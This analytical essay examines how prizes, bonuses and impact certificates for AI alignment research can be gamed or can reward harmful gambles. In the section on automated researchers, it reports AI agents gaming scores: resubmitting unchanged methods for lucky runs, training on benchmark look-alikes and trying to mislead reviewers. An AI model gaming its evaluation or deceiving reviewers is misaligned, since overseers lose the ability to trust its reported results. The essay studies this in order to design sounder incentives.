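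Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people exploit a measure for aims that differ from the funder's. A team that knows which test a funder uses can train its model on close copies of the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A bounty for finding deceptive AI models would have the same weakness if people could train deceptive models themselves.

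Optimizing for a measure can make it useless or even cause harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the score and the goal occur. Suppose one method in a thousand does nothing useful but gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. A funder that picks the highest-scoring of ten methods has a 1% chance of choosing a useless one this way. If it picks from 5,000, the chance is over 99%, so a wider search gives a worse result.

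### Work that nobody measures

Paying for a score can do harm, even if the score is accurate, when it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be best in such cases, even if the worker does not mind risk.

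Suppose an alignment researcher divides her week between raising a benchmark score and working out why her method succeeds or fails. She is happy to work 40 hours for a fixed salary and does not care how she divides them. The value of her work is the product of the hours she spends on the two tasks. If the funder asks her to split her time evenly, she produces 20 × 20 = 400. If the funder adds even a small bonus for the score, every hour she spends on understanding costs her money. She might then work 45 hours, all on the score, and produce 45 × 0 = 0.

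The example is extreme because the unmeasured task is essential and every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the bonus for one task should be smaller when competing tasks are harder to measure. But if understanding a method also makes it easier to improve the score, the two tasks support each other and a larger bonus makes sense.

A grant is like the fixed salary in this example, so the result supports push funding when nobody can score the most important part of the work, provided that researchers care enough to do it without a bonus. Many alignment researchers probably do, but a funder can't easily tell which ones.

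Strong incentives can also lead to fraud. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018) describes how staff at Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales targets. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it had to pay $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where officials judged schools by test results, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and implicated 178 teachers and principals. These cases show that cheating can spread through an organisation even when most of its members did not set out to commit fraud. They are famous because they were so bad, so they don't show how common cheating is.

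### The best bonus for a distorted score

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the score and what creates value, and their risk, which is the part of the score that depends on chance. A simple model shows how distortion limits what a bonus can achieve.

Suppose a researcher puts effort a₁ into improving results on known tests and a₂ into understanding why models fail. Together these form the vector a = (a₁, a₂). The value of her work is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of a unit of each kind of effort. Her score is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Her effort costs her ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit is harder than the one before. If the funder pays a bonus of b per point, she chooses a to maximise

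b(g·a) − ½|a|²

The solution is a = bg. She therefore divides her effort according to what the score rewards, regardless of what is valuable. The surplus, which is the value of her work minus the cost of her effort, is

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is largest when b = f·g / |g|², and it then equals

(f·g)² / (2|g|²) = ½|f|² cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the funder could choose her effort directly, it would set a = f and get a surplus of ½|f|². A score that points in the same direction as the value loses nothing, while a score at right angles to it is useless. Multiplying every score by ten makes no difference, because the funder can divide the bonus by ten.

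Suppose f = (1, 3) and g = (2, 1), so understanding is worth three times as much as test results but counts for half as much in the score. The best bonus is 1, which yields a surplus of 2.5 out of a possible 5. Raising the bonus to 2 doubles the value of the work but quadruples the cost of the effort, which leaves no surplus. The score also doubles, so a funder that looked only at scores would think the larger bonus had worked well.

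A third activity, such as training on questions that resemble the test, might raise the score without creating any value. If its weight in the score is 2, then f = (1, 3, 0) and g = (2, 1, 2). The best bonus falls to 5/9 and the surplus to about 1.39.

| Situation | Bonus | Effort on tests, understanding, gaming | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder chooses the effort | None | 1, 3, 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
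| No gaming possible, best bonus | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No gaming possible, double bonus | 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gaming possible, bonus unchanged | 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Gaming possible, best bonus | 5/9 | 1.11, 0.56, 1.11 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

If the funder leaves the bonus at 1 when gaming becomes possible, the score rises from 5 to 9 while the value of the work stays the same.

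A less distorted measure may also be noisier. An expert panel might weight the two useful activities as (1, 2), which is close to their true values, and be hard to game. Without noise, the panel would yield a surplus of 4.9. But panels are inconsistent, and researchers dislike pay that depends on luck. In the standard model that Holmstrom uses, noise adds a term rσ² to |g|² in the formulas, where σ² is the variance of the error and r measures the researcher's dislike of risk. If rσ² is 5, the panel yields 2.45, almost the same as a precise but distorted benchmark that nobody can game. If reviewers' errors are independent, doubling the size of the panel would halve the variance and raise the surplus to about 3.3, before subtracting the reviewers' fees.

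In this model, a researcher does nothing without a bonus. The model is therefore too pessimistic about grants and describes contestants who enter for the money better than researchers who would do the work anyway.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A model's safety score can go up without any alignment research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. A funder that paid for these scores would mostly reward whoever trained the most capable model, and companies already have plenty of reasons to train capable models.

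A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something real. For instance, a more capable model may make fewer false claims. The funder should pay only for what the research added, which it can estimate by comparing the new model with others of similar capability. If those models usually score 80 and the new one scores 83, the funder should credit the research with about 3 points.

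The correlations come from models released by 2024 and may differ for current ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) avoided much of the problem by comparing each model with itself before and after training. It also banned training data generated by larger models, so nobody could raise a score by copying a more capable system. A prize could use the same rules, with the sponsor choosing the model that all contestants must improve.

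### Faulty tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. All 138 were problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed to solve. In one case, the tests required a particular function name that was not in the instructions. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed each problem, and programming should be one of the easier skills to test because a computer can run the finished code.

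OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. The problems came from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data.

Together, these two faults could send a prize to the wrong entrant. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. Suppose a sponsor had offered a prize for solving 90% of the set. If nobody could solve the faulty problems without having seen the answers, an honest entrant could reach only about 84%. The sponsor would have to pay nobody, or pay someone whose model had seen answers in training.

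OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, but in 9.4% of tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. A sponsor using this benchmark could have refused to pay for correct work and paid for incomplete work.

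OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure its models, but its findings are more credible because it created SWE-bench Verified and published evidence that its own models had seen the answers. Tests of honesty are probably harder to get right than tests of code, because nobody can run a program to find out what a model believes.

### Automated researchers that work to a score

In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research for a score. They chose ten known problems, including flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

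To guard against gaming, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent could not do well if it neglected one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. They also failed any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. They never showed the agents the test questions, and they hid one further benchmark completely.

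The highest-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They improved behaviour in almost all of the tests with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is good evidence that using several varied tests can make a score much harder to game.

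The study's comparison with people is less informative. Researchers with experience in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

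An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, or about $6 for each scored method, excluding the cost of training the small models. Attempts are now so cheap that a sponsor that pays for high scores should expect some contestants to make hundreds and submit the luckiest one.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation improved its score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and it was a resubmission of a method that already worked well.

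The true rate of cheating may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspicious cases, and it may have overlooked tricks that seemed reasonable to it. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. AI agents in other settings have targeted the systems that score them. A contest sponsor would have much less control than Anthropic, which could read the agents' reasoning, inspect all their code and block their access to the hidden data.

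In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check, and the close scores don't show that the two models are almost equally safe.

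All ten problems already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe. The guarded diamond problem is hard to check because a false report that the diamond is safe can look the same to the judges as a true one. A good score on flattery is weak evidence that agents could solve it.

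### Hidden tests and judges who can overrule a score

A sponsor can keep some of its test questions secret, as Chen and colleagues did. But each time contestants see their score on the secret questions, they learn something about how to raise it. The sponsor should therefore use those questions only once, on final entries, and write new ones for the next contest. It should also publish the used questions afterwards and allow appeals, since the coding audits showed that correct work can fail hidden requirements.

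Keeping a test secret reduces gaming but does not correct the score's other distortions. In the numerical model, a completely effective hidden test would raise the surplus from 1.39 to 2.5. The other 2.5 of possible surplus would still be lost because the score would give too little weight to understanding.

Judges can correct some of this if they can overrule the score. OpenAI favours privately written tasks and trained reviewers who assess each solution as a whole, although it admits that this takes a lot of resources. A cheaper option is to use scores to choose five finalists and have experts examine only those. The finalists would have to explain how their methods work. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents had to write such an explanation before they saw any results, and an AI reviewer compared it with the code. This made it harder to hide a trick or invent a justification afterwards.

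Letting judges overrule a score makes a contest harder to trust, because contestants have already spent their money by the time the judges decide. The sponsor could list the grounds for disqualification in advance and promise the prize to the next eligible finalist, so that it saves nothing by rejecting a winner. This protects contestants from a sponsor that wants to keep its money, but judges with poor taste could still reject good work.

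### Delayed payment and random audits

Holmstrom points to a proposal for paying chief executives through escrow accounts that are adjusted as new information arrives. A prize could work similarly. Suppose a sponsor pays $40,000 when a method passes a test and another $60,000 if it still works on new models two years later. If a sound method has an 80% chance of passing the second test, its developers earn $88,000 on average. If a method that games the first test has a 20% chance, its developers earn $52,000 on average. Both teams would earn $100,000 if the sponsor paid the full prize after the first test.

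The delay also costs honest contestants money. For someone who needs a return of 20% a year, the $88,000 is worth only about $73,000 today. The second test must also differ meaningfully from the first. A useful condition for the second payment would be that improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not check for theirs.

Random audits suit programmes that make many small payments better. Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 for each evaluation task that someone builds, and a contributor could save $300 of work by faking the quality checks. If the sponsor catches him, he loses the $1,000 and another $5,000 he would have earned from later tasks. Cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. If an audit exposes four cheats out of five, the sponsor needs to audit just over 6% of the tasks. Auditing one in ten at $500 each would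 cost an average of $50 per task.

This calculation depends on the threat of losing future work, which is weak if people can return under another name, as some did at curl. With a single large prize, there may be no future work to lose. Suppose cheating raises a team's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. The sponsor would have to catch more than half of cheating winners to make honesty the better choice. Since there is only one winner, the sponsor should check that entry thoroughly.

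### Smaller bonuses and separate jobs

Prizes for reaching a threshold are especially easy to game. Holmstrom gives the example of a salesperson who has met this month's target and delays further sales until next month. A contestant can also exploit luck by repeating a run until one passes the threshold. Suppose a prize requires a score of 90, a method's true score is 88, and the random error in each run has a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run has about a 2% chance of reaching 90, but 50 runs have a 68% chance of reaching it at least once. The sponsor can prevent this by running the final entry itself 25 times and using the average score.

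The sponsor could also pay a fixed amount for each point of improvement, so that no single point brings a large payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that such payments are best in a model where a worker can watch her results and adjust her effort as she works. The sponsor would still have to average several runs, because otherwise contestants would gain from submitting their luckiest one.

Paying less per point makes every form of gaming less attractive. But a prize cannot be small if it has to attract contestants who pay their own costs. A grant towards those costs allows a much smaller prize, as it did for the researcher with $80,000 in savings. Combining push and pull funding therefore reduces gaming as well as the risk to researchers.

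Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another. The first worker can then earn large bonuses without neglecting anything important, while the second receives a salary. An alignment funder could pay bounties to people who repeat published experiments or find errors in benchmarks, and give grants to people who study why models fail. But the two jobs are sometimes hard to separate, because a researcher who has spent months studying why a model deceives people may be the best person to write a test for deception.

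## Rewarding gambles that could do harm

A researcher who games a test wastes the funder's money, but some research does actual harm, for example by giving dangerous people an idea they would not have had. Funders who pay for results rarely charge anyone for the damage. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who posts as Ofer argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that impact certificates could therefore finance projects that everybody expects to do more harm than good.

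### How a harmful project can be profitable

If a project does terrible damage, no retroactive funder buys its certificate, and the owner loses what he paid for it, just as he would if the project had achieved nothing. An investor who cares only about profit therefore has no reason to distinguish a harmless failure from a disaster. When he compares projects of equal cost, he considers only the size of the possible reward and his chance of receiving it.

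Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm. A retroactive funder will pay the full $100,000 for a success. The last column of the table adds a bond, a deposit that the investor loses if the project does harm.

| Outcome | Society | Investor | Investor with a $60,000 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (50%) | +$80,000 | +$80,000 | +$80,000 |
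| Harmful (50%) | −$220,000 | −$20,000 | −$80,000 |
| Average | −$70,000 | +$30,000 | $0 |

Without the bond, the investor expects to gain $30,000 from a project that costs society $70,000 on average. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, since the investor knows the odds and the funder pays a fair price for a real benefit.

Letting pessimists bet against the certificate, as they can against overpriced shares, would not help here. The certificate is worth $50,000 on average, so anyone who bets that it is worth less should expect to lose money. The problem can also arise when harm is much less likely than in this example. In *Impact Markets* (2022), a post about the practical problems of certificates, Alexander imagined a $1 million malaria project with a 75% chance of bringing $5 million in benefits and a 25% chance of side effects costing $100 million. The investor expects to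 make $2.75 million, while the expected loss to society is more than $20 million.

Having many possible buyers makes the problem worse, because an investor needs only one to buy the certificate, and careful funders can't lower the price that a careless one will pay. Suppose funders try to avoid rewarding reckless projects, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the $20,000 project deserved support. With a single funder, the investor would lose $15,000 on average, and so stays away. With ten funders who judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pay for a success, and the investor gains about $12,600 on average.

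If investors can resell certificates, the eventual buyer may not be in the market yet. One of the essay's authors used OpenAI as an example, without claiming that the company is harmful. If investors thought there was a 10% chance that someone would eventually pay $1 billion for certificates in OpenAI, the certificates could sell for about $100 million now. That could happen even if everyone today believed that founding the company was a bad idea.

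### Grants and companies

Grant recipients don't pay for the damage they do either. But a grant pays the same amount however the project turns out, so they gain less from gambling, and a funder who cares about the harm will refuse the $20,000 project. A mistaken grant-maker can still fund a project that all the others consider dangerous, but that grant-maker at least has to believe it is a good idea. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer point out that a market could finance the project even if nobody believes that.

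A market also tends to attract projects that grant-makers have rejected. The 2024 Astral Codex Ten round reserved certificates for rejected applicants, so anyone whose project the grant-makers had judged too dangerous could seek funding again. Most rejected projects were probably not dangerous, since grant-makers turn down many harmless proposals because they lack the money or doubt the plan will work.

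Some readers of the essay compared certificates to shares in a company. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, even if the company causes far more damage than it can pay for. Countries accept this because investors would otherwise avoid many useful new businesses. The same reasoning could support impact markets, and one reader thought it unfair to require charitable projects to have protections that profit-seeking ones don't need.

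The comparison with companies works best for harm that people notice. A company that injures its customers may lose them, they can sue it for whatever it owns, and regulators can make it stop. These remedies do little after a researcher publishes a dangerous idea, because the idea can spread even if she never works on it again. Companies can cause that kind of harm too, but that is a weak reason to create another way to reward work that risks it.

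### Prizes without investors

Much of the argument also applies to ordinary prizes. A contestant who spends $20,000 of her own money on the same project, hoping for a $100,000 prize, also expects to gain $30,000 and pays nothing for the harm. But she is more likely than an outside investor to care about the consequences, and less likely to be able to risk the money. Certificates therefore fund more gambles than prizes do, both good and bad.

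A prize usually has one sponsor and one set of rules, so contestants can't hope that a more careless buyer will come along. If the sponsor announces that it will disqualify reckless work, contestants have good reason to believe it. Most prizes also pay within months, although this may be too soon for harm to show. A billion-dollar prize for solving alignment would be more dangerous than a $5,000 award, because it might tempt people to run experiments they would otherwise consider too risky.

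Awards for work that researchers finished before the award existed can't have encouraged them to gamble. But if the awards become regular, researchers will start to take them into account. Bounties can also encourage risky behavior when testers can earn money by demonstrating dangerous abilities outside a sealed environment. An advance purchase commitment is somewhat safer if the buyer can include a safety test in the contract, but the test will catch only the dangers the buyer thought of.

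### Making investors pay for harm

One reader of the essay proposed that everyone who wants a retroactive reward should first post a bond. If the funder decides that the project did harm, it destroys the money, so it has no financial reason to reach that verdict unfairly. If a project costs c and has a probability p of earning a reward B, and the funder takes the bond whenever the project does not succeed, the bond that removes the investor's average profit is

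(pB − c) / (1 − p)

This gives $60,000 in the first example and $11 million in Alexander's. If the $20,000 project had only a 1% chance of doing harm, the bond would need to be $7.9 million. The project would be worth stopping only if the possible harm exceeded that amount, but very few researchers or investors could deposit so much. Bonds are therefore least practical against unlikely disasters, which are among alignment researchers' main concerns.

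The funder also has to prove the harm. If a paper makes AI development slightly faster everywhere, nobody can observe how fast it would have been without the paper. If the funder can prove harm in only a quarter of the cases where it occurs, the bond in the first example has to rise from $60,000 to $240,000, which is more than the harm itself.

Harm may also take years to appear. Suppose the funder holds a $60,000 bond for ten years at 4% interest a year, and the investor could have earned 20% a year elsewhere. The delay costs him about $46,000 in present value, even if he gets the whole bond back. If the funder cannot tell dangerous projects from safe ones, it has to demand the same bond from investors in both. Investors would then turn down a harmless project with an expected profit of $30,000.

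People may also disagree about whether a project did harm. In the discussion of the essay, one of its authors doubted that anyone could reliably say whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic had been good for the world. A funder would then find it awkward to take $60,000 from a well-meaning colleague, and a court might not allow it.

Other readers suggested compulsory insurance. The insurer would pay for whatever harm a trusted board later found, and would have to assess the risk when setting the premium. A fair premium for the $20,000 project would be $100,000, so nobody would invest in it. But an insurer can go bankrupt, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody alive to pay or collect. The researcher would also have to buy the insurance before starting, because otherwise they could wait until the project had succeeded and avoid paying for the risk of failure.

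The funder could instead deduct the harm from what the same investor earned on other projects. An investor due $60,000 from safe projects would then have as much to lose as if he had posted a $60,000 bond. This is easier for successful investors than finding new money for a bond, but it has no effect on a newcomer who backs a single project. Experienced investors could avoid the deduction by taking their profits out early or using a separate company for each gamble. The funder could respond by delaying payments and requiring real names, but honest investors would also find the market less attractive.

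### Judging the gamble instead of the result

Drescher had worked out a different solution before Cotton-Barratt and Ofer published their essay. Funders would value a finished project at what it achieved or at what people should have expected it to achieve, whichever was lower. The $20,000 project had an expected value of −$50,000, even before subtracting its cost, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded. If all funders reliably followed this rule, investors would have no reason to finance such projects.

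Taken literally as a pricing rule, it would also discourage many good projects that are likely to fail. A harmless project that costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good has an expected value of $20,000. If the funder pays only $20,000 for a success, the investor gets back $4,000 on average. The 2024 market's pricing rule, described in Manifund's *Retro funder profile*, avoids this problem. A funder that would have granted the harmless project $20,000 would pay $100,000 for its success. The same funder would pay nothing for the harmful project, because it would never have given that project a grant.

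Funders may find this rule hard to follow, because people tend to underestimate how risky a project was once it has turned out well. The $20,000 project is a bad idea if the chance of harm exceeds about 27%, but a funder who has seen it succeed might believe the chance was never more than 20% and pay for it. Investors would anticipate this mistake. An independent expert could record an estimate of the risk before the work begins, but one of the main reasons to use certificates is to avoid having to study each project in advance.

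Alexander thought that checking for possible bad effects would still be easier than predicting which projects would succeed. That is probably true of a charity that distributes mosquito nets, but the dangers of a new idea for training AI systems may be as hard to foresee as its benefits. Even a well-designed rule does little if some funders ignore it and buy results they like.

### Screening projects and excluding fields

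A market's operators can refuse to list dangerous projects. In reply to the essay, Drescher and her colleagues, who ran a small site called Impact Markets, said they could hide or delete certificates, cap their value, limit resale or shut the site down. They also wanted to focus on finished writing, such as papers and articles, because if a certificate covered a whole organisation, the organisation might start with safe work and turn to something riskier later.

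These precautions are useful, especially while a market is small, but they only work if the operators recognise the danger and act on it, which they may not want to do. Shutting a site down would hurt investors who had bought certificates in good faith. Operators might also hope to sell certificates for their own work in building the market. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer therefore recommended that donors fund that work only in advance. Drescher's team said it would never enter its own certificates in a contest it judged, and was open to staying out of other contests.

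Rejected projects might go to a less careful site. One reader doubted this, because charitable buyers would avoid such a site, leaving investors with nobody to sell to. He later conceded that many charities and government funders do not worry much about unlikely disasters, so the less careful site might become the larger one. Impact Markets also pointed out that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already promise a reward for risky work. One of the critics answered that most people who would use an impact market would not otherwise look for such offers.

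A funder could avoid much of the danger by excluding whole fields. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer were most worried about work on human-made threats to humanity's survival and about efforts to expand the effective altruism movement. But excluding work on human-made threats would rule out much alignment research. A narrower rule might allow certificates for checking published experiments but not for new training methods, though the new methods might be more valuable.

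How strict the rule should be depends on how common dangerous projects are. Ofer believes that most work with a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe on this scale also has a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher considers this view unusual. She can think of few ways a typical post on the Effective Altruism Forum might do harm. If she is right, operators need to catch only a few exceptions, but on Ofer's view they would have to assess almost every important project as carefully as a grant-maker would, and the market would save little work.

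### How alignment research could do harm

Some alignment findings also help developers build more capable systems. Suppose a method for finding the causes of a model's mistakes also lets developers train it with 20% less computing power. They might use the savings to build a more capable model and have less time to make it safe. A judge who looks only at the reduction in mistakes would miss this harm. Paying for methods that many companies adopt could make the problem worse, because companies are especially keen to adopt methods that also improve their products.

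The Corrigibility Research Fund does not support work that it expects to notably accelerate AI capabilities. If such work also helps with corrigibility, Harms invites the researchers to contact him, but warns that he will probably direct them elsewhere. He can refuse a grant before the research begins, but when a prize rewards published work, he usually sees a paper only once it is public, and refusing to pay does not undo its effects. The rule can still influence what researchers do next if they know about it and expect him to apply it.

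Prizes for published work may also encourage people to publish things they should have kept private. A researcher with an impressive idea for building more capable AI may already want to publish it to help her career, and a cash award would give her another reason. Deleting her post later could draw more attention to it. Other people can learn what to try even from a public warning about a dangerous experiment. A sponsor could pay for sensitive work and keep it private, but fewer researchers could then check whether it was any good.

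A safety method can also do harm by making people too confident. A developer might release a model it would otherwise have delayed, because a new test seems to show that the model is honest. If the test misses the most skilful forms of deception, everyone might have been safer without it. The harm would probably appear only after the award, because the test would look successful at first. In the first example, an investor who receives $100,000 before anyone discovers the harm makes $80,000 whether the project was good or not, so the bond needed to remove his average profit rises from $60,000 to $160,000.

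Delaying part of the payment would help, as would paying other researchers to look for cases where the method fails. The Corrigibility Research Fund encourages work on the risks and drawbacks of corrigibility. Harms is less likely to fund work that presents corrigibility as a complete solution, because he worries about creating a false sense of security. This policy seems sensible, but a developer could still rely too heavily on a method even if the researcher makes only modest claims for it.

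### Whether this has happened

The harmful projects in the essay are hypothetical, and Cotton-Barratt and Ofer documented no case of certificates funding a harmful project. A reader asked for real examples of well-meaning people causing harm by doing what others had considered too dangerous. The reply was that Covid-19 might have escaped from a laboratory doing research meant to prevent pandemics. The origin of the virus is disputed, and the example did not involve impact certificates.

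Impact Markets received one entry that somewhat concerned a member of its team, an essay on the future of nuclear war that he thought might give bad actors new ideas. He had not studied it closely, but thought it was possibly the riskiest entry in the contest and possibly the most valuable. Judges could easily face the same difficulty with a paper on how an AI system might deceive its developers.

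In 2024, Alexander and Manifund screened projects to remove any that risked severe harm, and asked the final buyers not to reward work that could have been harmful. Neither the online Turing test nor the AI Safety Tokyo group seems likely to cause a catastrophe, so these projects tested the screening less than a new training method would have.

Trials this small can't reveal much about rare disasters. If one certificate in a thousand led to serious harm, there would be about a 99% chance that none of the 12 projects funded in 2024 did. The risk would also be greater in a market with billions of dollars to spend, because investors would have much more reason to look for dangerous projects with a large possible reward.

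## Effects on motivation, openness and choice of problems

Paying for results can change how researchers work even if nobody cheats or takes dangerous risks. A researcher who studied corrigibility because she thought it mattered may start to ask whether it pays. She may also keep half-finished ideas to herself, or leave a problem that is slow to solve for one that has a prize.

### When pay displaces interest

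In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci let students play with a puzzle, paid one group for solving it, then let everyone play freely. The students he had paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour. A student who has earned money from puzzles concludes that she does them for money, and loses interest when the pay stops. People may also take an offer of money as a sign that a task is dull or difficult.

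In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested the effects of payment while it was still on offer. They paid 160 students in Haifa 60 shekels each to take a 50-question test, and offered some extra for each correct answer. In a second experiment, 90 pairs of teenagers collected money for charity door to door, and some pairs received a percentage of what they collected.

| | No extra payment | Small payment | Larger payment |
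|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (for 0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (for 1 shekel each), 34.1 (for 3 shekels each) |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (for 1%) | 219 (for 10%) |

In both experiments the small payment produced worse results than no payment. Much of the difference came from people who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students offered the small payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who received nothing extra and none in the two better-paid groups. The experimenters also told other students that they would earn money from someone else's results, and let them choose whether to offer that person the small payment at their own expense. For the test, 46 of 53 chose to offer it, so funders may also fail to anticipate that a small payment can worsen results.

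The evidence for harm is fairly weak. If small payments had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in ten in each experiment. Scores also varied widely within each group. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the largest gap between the groups' median scores was 13 answers, the same as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the students who earned 1 shekel per answer.

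The alignment contests paid far more than a tenth of a shekel, which was worth about three American cents. But Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that even a payment that is not small in itself can seem too small compared with everything else at stake. An expert who would review a difficult paper as a favour might refuse for $50. The Alignment Journal's plan to pay at least $500 probably avoids this problem.

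Other evidence suggests that rewards and motivation can support each other. In the earlier experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini review, praise increased people's interest in a task. Fixed payments did not reduce it, nor did rewards that people learned of only after finishing. Salaries and surprise awards for existing work should therefore be fairly safe, although people soon come to expect an annual award. *No Margin, no Mission?* describes a field experiment in Zambia in which hairdressers sold condoms for a public health organisation. Commissions did not seem to weaken their commitment to the cause, and the hairdressers who received public recognition instead of money sold the most.

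These experiments give sponsors reason to avoid very small payments and to make their awards prestigious. They are not a strong argument against large prizes, because none of them followed professional researchers for years.

### Giving new approaches time to fail

A funder that pays for every success may encourage researchers to repeat what already works. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this as a worker's choice, in each of two periods, between a familiar method, a new method and doing nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, the worker learns that it is better than the familiar one. The employer can see successes and failures but not which method the worker used.

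Suppose an alignment researcher has a familiar method that produces a useful result 50% of the time. A new method is equally likely to work 90% of the time or never. Her effort costs $1,000 per period, and learning the new method costs another $2,000. If she tries the new method first and switches to the familiar one if it fails, she produces 1.13 useful results on average over two periods, compared with 1 if she uses only the familiar method. The last two columns show her average earnings after subtracting the cost of her effort.

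| Her plan | Chance of success, first and second period | $10,000 for every success | $20,000 for a success in the second period only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method throughout | 50%, 50% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| New method first | 45%, 68% | $7,300 | $9,600 |
| Do nothing, then familiar method | 0%, 50% | $4,000 | $9,000 |

If the funder pays a researcher for every success, she does best with the familiar method. If it pays only for success in the second period, an early failure costs her no income and what she learns from it helps her later, so she tries the new method.

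Manso gives two reasons for not rewarding early success. An early reward would make the familiar method more attractive, because that method is more likely to succeed straight away. Waiting also lets the employer use the result of the second period as further evidence of what the worker did in the first. Under the best contract for encouraging new approaches, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. When a new approach is very likely to fail at first, it may even be best to pay for an early failure, because failing suggests that the worker tried the new approach. But that also rewards people for doing nothing, so the employer has to combine it with a large reward for later success.

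The employer has to commit to these terms at the start. Manso shows that encouraging new approaches through a series of one-period contracts is more expensive and sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idleness but also pushes employees towards the familiar method.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory with a computer game about running a lemonade stand. In each of 20 rounds, players chose a location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter to players, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was by the school, but it required a different recipe and price, so a player who moved there without changing them would probably earn less at first.

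| How players earned money | Players at the best location in the last round |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from rounds 11 to 20 | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits ended the game, with compensation | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| The same as the first group, but low early profits ended the game, without compensation | 45% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

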